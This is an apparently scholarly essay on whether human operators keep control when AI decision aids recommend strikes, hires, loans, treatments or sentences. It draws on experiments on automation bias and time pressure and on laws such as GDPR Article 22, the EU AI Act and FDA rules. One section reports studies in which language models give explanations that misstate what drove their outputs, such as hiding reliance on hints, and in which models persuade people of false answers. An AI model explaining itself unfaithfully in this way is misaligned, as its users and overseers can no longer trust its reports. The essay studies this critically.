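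A company may keep a system's reasons secret, but with many AI systems even experts can't state them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows two terms for this from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means experts can't say how the training data produced the model's internal settings, and inference opacity means they can't say why a given input leads to a given output. Inference opacity troubles the reviewer more because she is reviewing a particular building.

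Value judgements are easier to overlook. Suppose the aid puts the chance that the building is a command post at 95 per cent. If its designers treated bombing a home as 9 times as bad as sparing a command post, the aid should recommend a strike whenever that chance is above 90 per cent. If they treated it as 99 times as bad, the cut-off would be 99 per cent, and the aid should advise against a strike even though the evidence and the estimate are unchanged.

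*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes a recruiter, Susan, who cares about diversity and team spirit and uses software that ranks candidates. She can't see how it weighs experience against diversity. If she follows its ranking, the decision is less hers than if she had understood and endorsed those priorities, even if the ranking contains no mistake. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, and thinks it isn't enough for the software's priorities to match Susan's by luck. Software that only describes a case can have the same problem. A label such as "potentially cancerous" leaves a doctor free to remove a mole or monitor it, but somebody has already chosen what data to collect and how to classify it.

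### Responding to a verdict

Hiding the system's reasons strengthens the case for the joint view. An operator who sees only a verdict can respond to the fact that the system issued it, but not to the reasons behind it. In the case of the trucks, the reviewer knows a fact that undermines a premise of the recommendation, but cannot see that the recommendation depends on that premise. As with a pre-emptive reason, the weighing that mattered happened in the software.

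*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) argues that someone who endorses an opaque system's advice without knowing the reasons for it acts against her own autonomous agency. That seems too strong, since a patient who takes a pill on her doctor's advice, knowing nothing about its chemistry, does not usually act against her agency.

### Thermometers and experts

A nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. She knows that thermometers are reliable, which gives her a reason to believe the reading. She can respond to this reason as she does to others, since she would stop trusting the thermometer if she learned that somebody had dropped it. A defender of the input view can say the same about an opaque decision aid with a good record.

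Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether doctors need to understand an opaque system's reasons before using it. On what Holm (2023) calls the Validation View, they may use the system once it has passed established tests of safety and reliability. Holm defends the Explanation View, on which they also need to know why it produced its output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a reliable algorithm can justify belief in its output even if nobody can inspect its workings. Scientists trust microscopes because of the laws of optics, careful calibration and a community able to check what people report seeing.

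Durán, however, thinks a good score is not enough to justify believing a program's output. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and measured about 95 per cent accuracy. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that the original result was sound. Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however well the program sorts the photographs. An operator who has seen only an accuracy figure may therefore overestimate how much they know about a system's reliability.

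A system's track record is also an average, so it may not apply to an unusual case. A thermometer that reads 60 degrees in a living patient is obviously broken, and a human expert may hesitate when a question is beyond her. Lange points out that AI systems often lack such signs of failure. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that using opaque systems when the stakes are high undermines what doctors know.

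The comparison with instruments works best for facts. Investigators can, in principle, find out how often a decision aid has mistaken homes for command posts. They can't check in the same way whether it gave a civilian death the right weight, because no later discovery about the building would settle that. A thermometer doesn't raise this problem, because the nurse decides how high a fever must be to need treatment.

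### Giving the operator reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that decision-support systems should explain themselves much as a human expert would. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager whose hiring software recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. The software is biased against Black women, but an outside body has accredited it and Herbert reasonably trusts it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, because he knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

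In a second version, Herbert has already ranked April among his top three candidates because of her work experience, her grades from Yale and her foreign language. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues present this as a dilemma, because the recommendation adds nothing when Herbert and the software agree, and the software's opacity stops him from deciding responsibly when they disagree and his own reasons are not conclusive.

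Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Agreement can make Herbert more confident in his choice, which matters if he was considering another round of interviews. When the software disagrees with him, he has a reason to follow it if he knows its record is better than his. Baum and colleagues accept this but reply that the two records may be equally good. They add that a record is hard to establish in hiring, because it may be hard to tell whether a company found the best applicant.

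They want the software to report the considerations that actually affected its recommendation, how much each one counted, and whether any cancelled another. Suppose its data show that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software counts the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and also as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert agrees about the degree, but he is unscrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. If the software reported only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell what role the bribe had played or, therefore, where he disagreed.

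This proposal differs from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which a system can meet without explaining anything to its operator if the whole arrangement responds to the right reasons. Baum and colleagues are less hopeful about systems that act alone, and want a person to make the final decision in many cases. They base their argument on what that person knows rather than on what she controls, so they don't need Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but they note a link to it. If an agent must be able to act for the reason that favours her action, then Herbert can't act for the software's reason when it is hidden from him, and hiding it would weaken his control as well as his knowledge.

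Explaining a system's verdict fits the input view, because the operator can then weigh the considerations behind it. Similarly, how American law treats some medical software depends partly on whether doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

### When the reasons run out

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) argues that reasons often don't favour one option even when they are visible, though explanations of this kind assume they do. Kozlovski starts from Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be strange to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. One of his examples is a system that recommends which of two patients should receive an organ.

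Suppose a hospital has one kidney. Patient A would gain 12 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Patient B would gain 8 years and has waited 5. There are good reasons to choose either, and no fact settles how many years of life a year of waiting is worth. The patients aren't exactly equal, because if they were, one more month of life for A would settle the choice, and it doesn't. The software still needs a number for the value of a year of waiting. If its designers count a year of waiting as 0.8 years of life, A scores 12.8 and B scores 12.0. If they count it as 1.2, A scores 13.2 and B scores 14.0.

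A doctor who sees "Patient A" on the screen may read both files carefully, find good reasons for choosing A and approve. She would have approved B just as readily if the screen had shown B. She might pass both of the tests described earlier, since she would refuse a clearly unsuitable patient and would change her decision if the recommendation were reversed. Over a year, she looks like someone who uses the software as an input. But in this case her own weighing left both options open, and the figure of 0.8 determined which patient she approved.

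No single choice of this kind is a mistake, so nobody is likely to notice the pattern. But over hundreds of close cases, patients who have waited a long time would keep losing to patients with more years to gain, and the hospital would have a policy that perhaps nobody there had chosen.

Showing the doctor the software's reasons doesn't fully solve this. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that picks a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". That reason shows that the banana is a reasonable choice, but not why the planner picked it over the pear. The exact weights that Baum and colleagues ask for might mislead the doctor further, because 12.8 against 12.0 looks like a fact discovered about the patients. Kozlovski thinks an operator who finds several options reasonable may also be less inclined to contest the one the software picks.

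He considers the suggestion that systems should make no recommendation in such cases, but worries that they would be of little use if such cases are common. The hospital could instead have the software show both patients whenever a small change in the weights would reverse their order, or a committee could openly adopt 0.8 as its rule. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that when reasons leave a choice open, people can give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. A committee that knowingly adopted 0.8 would have done something like this, unlike a doctor who never saw the figure.

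### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Most recent experiments suggest that explanations make people follow AI advice more often, without making them much better at telling when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, mentioned earlier, found this effect with written explanations. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right three-quarters of the time. Participants followed 74.6 per cent of correct advice when it came with an explanation and 69.9 per cent when it didn't. They overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

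The researchers also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This lowered the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. People followed the overall advice more when the two conclusions agreed, but conflicting conclusions did not change their behaviour. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the conclusions agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement might be a sign that the advice is right, so participants had some reason to trust it.

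Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict such things as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of predictions from GPT-4o, an older model. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not reliably change. An exploratory analysis found that they followed both right and wrong predictions more often, which may explain this result. Of the 160 people who saw no explanation or a neutral one, 49 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw explanations written to persuade, though this difference may be due to chance.

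Experience may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI was wrong and participants disagreed with it, those new to AI who read text explanations switched to its answer in 73.3 per cent of cases. People with experience of AI did so in 36.9 per cent of cases with text, but in 59.0 per cent with bar charts. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions about teaching decisions misled both tutors and members of the public, whether the suggestions came as labels alone, with reasoning or with highlighted text. With labels alone, over-reliance rates were 66.0 per cent for tutors and 75.5 per cent for the public.

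People use AI advice better when they get something they can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, whereas links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict did not increase reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which showing the evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy, but the study included only ten people.

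An operator who can't see a system's reasons may still benefit from knowing how often it has been wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were very good at persuading people of false answers to scientific questions. But when people received outside feedback, they relied less on a model that had been unhelpful.

### Explanations that don't match the process

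Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) adds that it should include everything that causally mattered. Written reasoning from language models often fails this standard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged such hints more often in their working notes than in the answers users see, although it measured the gap only roughly, by counting keywords. Readers may not notice that an explanation is unfaithful. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), the mere appearance of an explanation may win trust even when its content is random.

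Suppose Herbert's software marks April down for her postcode, but the explanation it shows him cites her short work experience. Herbert checks, finds that she has less experience than the other applicants, and rejects her for that reason. He has some control, because he responded to a real consideration and would have objected if the claim about her experience had been false. But his decisions depend on applicants' postcodes, although he thinks they depend on experience. If April had had more experience, the software would still have ranked her low and cited some other weakness. If she had lived elsewhere, it would have recommended her and cited her grades.

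On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this damages ownership as well as responsiveness, because Herbert's view of how he decides no longer rests on good evidence. He may even be worse off than if he had received only a recommendation, because then he would have known that he didn't know the reasons for it. Baum and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring explanations to refer to what actually contributed to the recommendation. They allow a simplified explanation if it predicts roughly what the system would recommend in similar cases. Developers can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites and seeing whether the recommendation changes, but an operator with one application in front of her usually can't.

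An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it leads the reviewer to evidence. If the text beside the label "command post" cites an intercepted call, she can listen to the call and judge what it shows, even if the model never used it. Her control over the decision then comes from listening to the call, and she would also need to look for signs of families that the text had no reason to mention.

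## What changes when there is little time to decide?

Suppose a reviewer has ten seconds for each building. She can't listen to an intercepted call, which would take a few minutes, and she misses the washing on the balconies, which she would have noticed if she had five minutes. Her eyesight and judgement are as good as ever, so she still has the capacity to respond to the reasons against the strike, but she has no chance to use it.

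Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Fischer and Ravizza's theory has no separate opportunity condition. Receptivity and reactivity are capacities, and Fischer holds that people can be responsible even if they had no opportunity to act differently. This might suggest that the hurried reviewer has all the control she needs.

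But a ten-second limit may stop the reviewer before she examines the balconies, and then it is part of the sequence that actually led to her approval. The hidden steering fault in Fischer's example never comes into play. The time limit is like that fault only if she would have stopped looking after ten seconds anyway.

The theory also tests the mechanism that actually operated, not everything the person is capable of. If that mechanism was a ten-second glance, the test is which reasons she could notice in ten seconds. She might see a red cross on the roof and miss the washing. If the mechanism was "looking at the picture and thinking", we can imagine her doing it for five minutes, and she passes easily. So the theory requires opportunity only indirectly, and only if we count the shortage of time as part of the mechanism.

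### Experiments with a clock

A hurried person might deliberate as usual but faster, or stop deliberating and defer to the AI. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, and two weeks later saw the same images with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing.

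In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI help, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, though 19 cases in each group are too few to show much. Some experts might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without AI help.

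*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment, treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, so raising the AI's estimate by 20 points would have raised the expert's final estimate by about 8 points without the countdown and nearly 10 with it. This looks like ordinary weighing, since the experts' own estimates counted slightly more than the AI's even with the countdown. Giving the AI more weight under time pressure was also reasonable, because the experts were less accurate on their own when they had to hurry.

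Haste had a larger effect in an experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). In it, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Most had help from an AI that recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. Half of the participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people repeated the AI's bad answers 41 per cent of the time without the timer and 59 per cent with it. When they had to answer before seeing the advice, the figures were 36 and 44 per cent.

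The earlier trials in which people judged before seeing the AI's advice lacked this comparison. Judging first clearly reduced how often people repeated the AI's mistakes when there was a timer, though it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, but it made no reliable difference without one. Some of the hurried copying may have been sensible, because half the AI's bad answers were medicines that would work but were not the best. Among people who saw the advice at once, the timer cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

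In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then said, with no time limit on answering, whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a facial recognition system that they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their answers. They changed them in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look.

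This doesn't show that haste made people more willing to defer to the system, because their first answers were worse after a short look, so they disagreed with it more often and had more occasions to switch. They also didn't accept the system's mistakes reliably more often, but it made only two mistakes at each speed, too few to rule out an effect. At every speed, they would have done better by always following the system.

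In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was right about half of them. In the hurried rounds, participants earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Under this pressure, those who saw explanations written by ChatGPT became significantly worse at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice.

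Participants in this experiment took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, so on average the limit left them enough time to work at their usual pace. They still rushed, taking about 20 seconds per timed review. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it", but described looking for typos and missing punctuation in the untimed ones. This participant seems to have switched to a different way of deciding under time pressure, which supports the different-mechanism reading of automation bias better than the pathologists' results do.

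The evidence that people rely more on AI when they are short of time is mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link as established enough to test a new measure of reliance by imposing a time limit. But in an experiment by Cao and others, described by Swaroop and her co-authors, people who had less time to reconsider after seeing an AI's advice usually relied on it less. Perhaps people in a hurry keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if its advice comes first and their own if it comes later. This may also have happened aboard the USS Vincennes, if the crew had already decided that an attack was coming. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

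### Deferring as a policy

Airline pilots also follow a policy of deferring to their collision-avoidance system, which tells them to climb or descend when they have well under a minute to act. In July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew descended, as their system instructed. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

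The joint view fits a cockpit where pilots obey the software well, because the software works out which way to go and the pilots don't work it out again. Yet this seems a good way to make the decision. The people who adopted the policy did most of the weighing years before the flight, when they had plenty of time and could study how the system performs in exactly this kind of emergency. They knew that delay is itself the danger, and that a pilot who improvises can defeat both systems, because the two coordinate their instructions.

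*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot whose drone rapidly lists targets, one of which is a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy. In the rush, the pilot might overlook the mistake. A policy of obeying such targeting software would be hard to defend, since whether someone is a legitimate target depends on facts that no one can settle in advance. The hurry is also often avoidable, because a target such as a block of flats will usually still be there in an hour.

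The best-known allegation of hurried targeting concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and that reviewers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

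Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. In their account, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They cite a single article from 2024, so the length of the reviews remains in dispute.

If the officers were right, a reviewer could check 180 names an hour and would respond to hardly any reason except the target's sex, a much narrower pattern than Fischer and Ravizza's regular receptivity. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders had made the crucial choice, how much doubt to tolerate, before any reviewer saw a name.

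### Checking beforehand

Van den Hoven's duty to check equipment beforehand applies to the reviewer as well as to pilots. Once a recommendation appears, she may have no reasonable choice but to follow it, so most of her responsibility comes earlier. She ought to refuse strikes on homes, and she should find out before taking the job whether the system will let her. She should also ask how many buildings she will get in a shift, whether she can pause the queue, and what happens to reviewers who fall behind.

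She may be unable to find out, or unable to change what she finds. A conscript, for example, can hardly turn down the posting. The duty then passes to people who can act, such as the commander who decides how many reviewers to employ or the engineers who decide whether the queue can pause. Everyone may assume somebody else has checked, so the duty must ultimately rest with someone who has the power to slow the work down or do without the system.

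Asking questions may not be enough for the check. Haduong and Smith's participants had enough time on average but still rushed, and a commander who knew only that reviewers needed 30 seconds and had 30 seconds would not notice if they rushed too. It would be better to run the whole process at its real speed, include some buildings known to be homes, and count how many of those the reviewers catch.

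Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about whether careful planning is enough to preserve human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two proposals. Under the first, good planning that follows NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Under the second, a person must also decide shortly before each attack. If a family moves into a target building after the planning is done, the planners can't know about it. A person who decides just before the attack might find out, but not if they have only ten seconds to decide.

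In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. One possible reason, given by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, is that a person can be in the loop and only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

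*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) covers what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. To judge whether human approval amounts to control, Congress would need to know how long reviewers have for each recommendation and who set that limit.

### Who sets the pace?

Five reviewers who split 600 recommendations over a ten-hour shift have five minutes for each. If the software produces 6,000, they have 30 seconds. A commander can therefore change what reviewers are able to notice by changing the number of reviewers, the length of the shift or the number of recommendations, without retraining anyone or altering how the software assesses a building.

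Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, American units using the Maven Smart System needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The software took over much of the work, so each person didn't have to think a hundred times as fast. An army can use the time it saves to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* notes a concern that machines' decision cycles drive people instead of supporting them. The machine's speed makes this possible, but people decide how many of its recommendations to act on and how soon.

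Time pressure can determine which decision process takes place, but it doesn't weigh reasons, so it can't be part of what decides in the way that software can. The pathologists seem to have kept weighing two estimates, with slightly different weights. A hurried reviewer who follows that pattern uses her usual process with less opportunity to notice things. The participant who "just went with it" stopped looking for clues, and a reviewer who does the same has switched to a process in which only the software assesses the building. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) makes a similar distinction in a simulated air traffic control task. It uses a computational model to separate people's use of an aid as an adviser from their use of it as a more direct trigger for their responses.

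Whoever sets the pace may therefore be choosing between these mechanisms, perhaps without realising it. Time pressure can also affect decisions after it ends. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people solved the alien puzzles in alternating blocks with and without a timer. The timer did not reliably increase how often they repeated the AI's bad answers, but this may be because people who had worked with the timer kept answering quickly after it was removed. A reviewer who has spent a year giving each building twenty seconds might still do so when she has an hour.

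## Where do existing laws draw the line?

A bank employee who has twenty seconds to review each loan application and its credit score may refuse everyone with a low score. If a rejected applicant asks who turned her down and why, the bank can point to the score, and the company that calculated the score can point to the bank. Judges and legislators have had to settle disputes like this, so several laws now contain a test for whether software informs a decision or makes it. The tests differ, partly because the people who wrote them were trying to prevent different problems.

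### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells its scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how much each one counted. SCHUFA also used the input view as a legal defence, saying that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

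Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low.

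The CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as the decision, so it didn't have to ask how carefully anyone at the bank had thought. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, whatever a bank employee did with the result. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the bank might have replied that a person made it. The applicant would also have had trouble getting an explanation. People subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but SCHUFA could have answered that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally doesn't have the information. The Court gave this gap in protection as a reason for rejecting the view that a score is only a preparatory step.

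Because the score counts as a decision, EU law prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid authorisation.

The ruling is closer to the joint view than to the input view, because it treats a score as more than information for the bank to weigh. But the Court treated the score as a decision in its own right, whereas on the joint view the bank's employee and the software decide together. The German court's finding covers only low scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score but examine the other applicants carefully. The software then largely determines the refusals but is only an input to the approvals.

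### Meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are less restricted than in the EU. Organisations can generally make important decisions about people this way, provided they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

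Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published a draft interpretation in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant facts into account and have the authority to change the outcome. The review should happen in every case and before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough.

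Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, since designers finish their work long before anyone's case comes up. A defender of the joint view can exclude most programmers from the deciding mechanism for much the same reason. However, the ICO treats some choices made in advance as decisions. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the shop made the decision and the machine only applied the shop's rule. But if a lettings platform analyses a person's rental history and behaviour and then blocks them from renting an expensive property, the system has made a decision about that person.

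The ICO also looked at how employers use recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. The evidence indicated that they were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button each time.

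This is the closest any of these rules comes to the line between the input view and the joint view. The score is an input when the manager weighs it against a green candidate's answers, but for a red candidate only the software does any weighing. An investigator must therefore examine each decision separately, as with the reviewer and her buildings.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Under this test, the decisions of the manager who glances at red candidates would not count as entirely automated, since the manager could have rejected the software's output at any time. Parliament has in effect treated the power to refuse as enough human involvement for the intelligence services but not for employers.

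EPIC, an American privacy group, complained that the ICO's draft guidance covers an extremely narrow class of automated decisions. If a person properly reviews an applicant's file, the decision falls outside the rules, even if a biased score influenced the reviewer.

### Material influence

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a much lower threshold. It lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and treats systems for these uses as high-risk. A listed system is exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, check for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that translates application forms might qualify.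 The exemption is never available to a listed system that profiles people, so a credit score like SCHUFA's would count as high-risk even if a lender paid little attention to it.

This exemption separates software that matters to the outcome from software that hardly does. It doesn't separate the input view from the joint view, because inputs can influence decisions too. A recruiter who weighs an AI's ranking against a stack of CVs is using the ranking as an input, but the ranking system would still be high-risk.

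Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers as a particular concern. But awareness may not be enough, since flawed recommendations seem to have misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

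Neither article applies to the listed uses yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting aid even after that date.

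### A basis that doctors can review

American law on medical software asks what the doctor can find out. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
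2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is close to a legal version of the input view. If the doctor can see why the software recommends a drug, she can weigh those reasons along with everything else she knows about the patient. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends giving her a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, the data they used, and relevant facts about the patient, noting any that are missing. It recommends this even for proprietary software. It adds that a recommendation is easier for doctors to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic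 to the patient. A developer whose own experts can't explain why a model produced a particular output would struggle to show them this.

The third criterion concerns the form of the output. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but under the FDA's reading a single specific directive does not. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may now recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history. The agency seems less worried about single recommendations than Pavlin and van Diggelen were at the session in The Hague.

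Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the FDA still considers urgency, but now under the fourth criterion instead of the third. They give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicts future risk in general, the FDA does not intend to regulate it as a device. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor probably won't have time to review the basis of the prediction. An alarm for sepsis or stroke fails for the same reason, and also because it gives a specific diagnosis.

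The FDA also argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper by Cummings. Experiments since then have given mixed results, but the rule doesn't depend on this claim, because a doctor who has no time to read the grounds for a recommendation can't review them, even if she distrusts the software. A bigger problem is that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical, as Covington, another law firm, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Twenty-four hours is too short for the heart software, but a developer whose product predicts the next two weeks would have to guess whether that is long enough.

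The test applies to what the software is intended for, before any doctor has used it. Software can pass even if a doctor later defers to it completely and never opens the explanation. A tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms fails the first criterion even if the radiologist examines every image herself. We therefore can't infer from whether software is a device whether it was part of what decided in a particular patient's case.

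### Risk scores in sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered risk scores whose basis nobody in the courtroom could see. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

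Loomis argued that using COMPAS scores at his sentencing was unfair because the company that made the program kept its weighting of the factors secret, so he couldn't challenge the scores properly. The court disagreed, partly because he could check the answers and public records that went into them. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must identify other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report they receive must warn them of the program's limitations, including its secrecy. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it.

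These limits are meant to keep the score an input. The court was satisfied that Loomis's judge had respected them, partly because the judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the scores. I don't think his statement is good evidence. People can misjudge their own contribution, as Douer and Meyer's students partly did, and a judge whose sentence is under appeal also has a reason to play down the software. Even if he would have given the same sentence without the scores, they could still have helped produce it.

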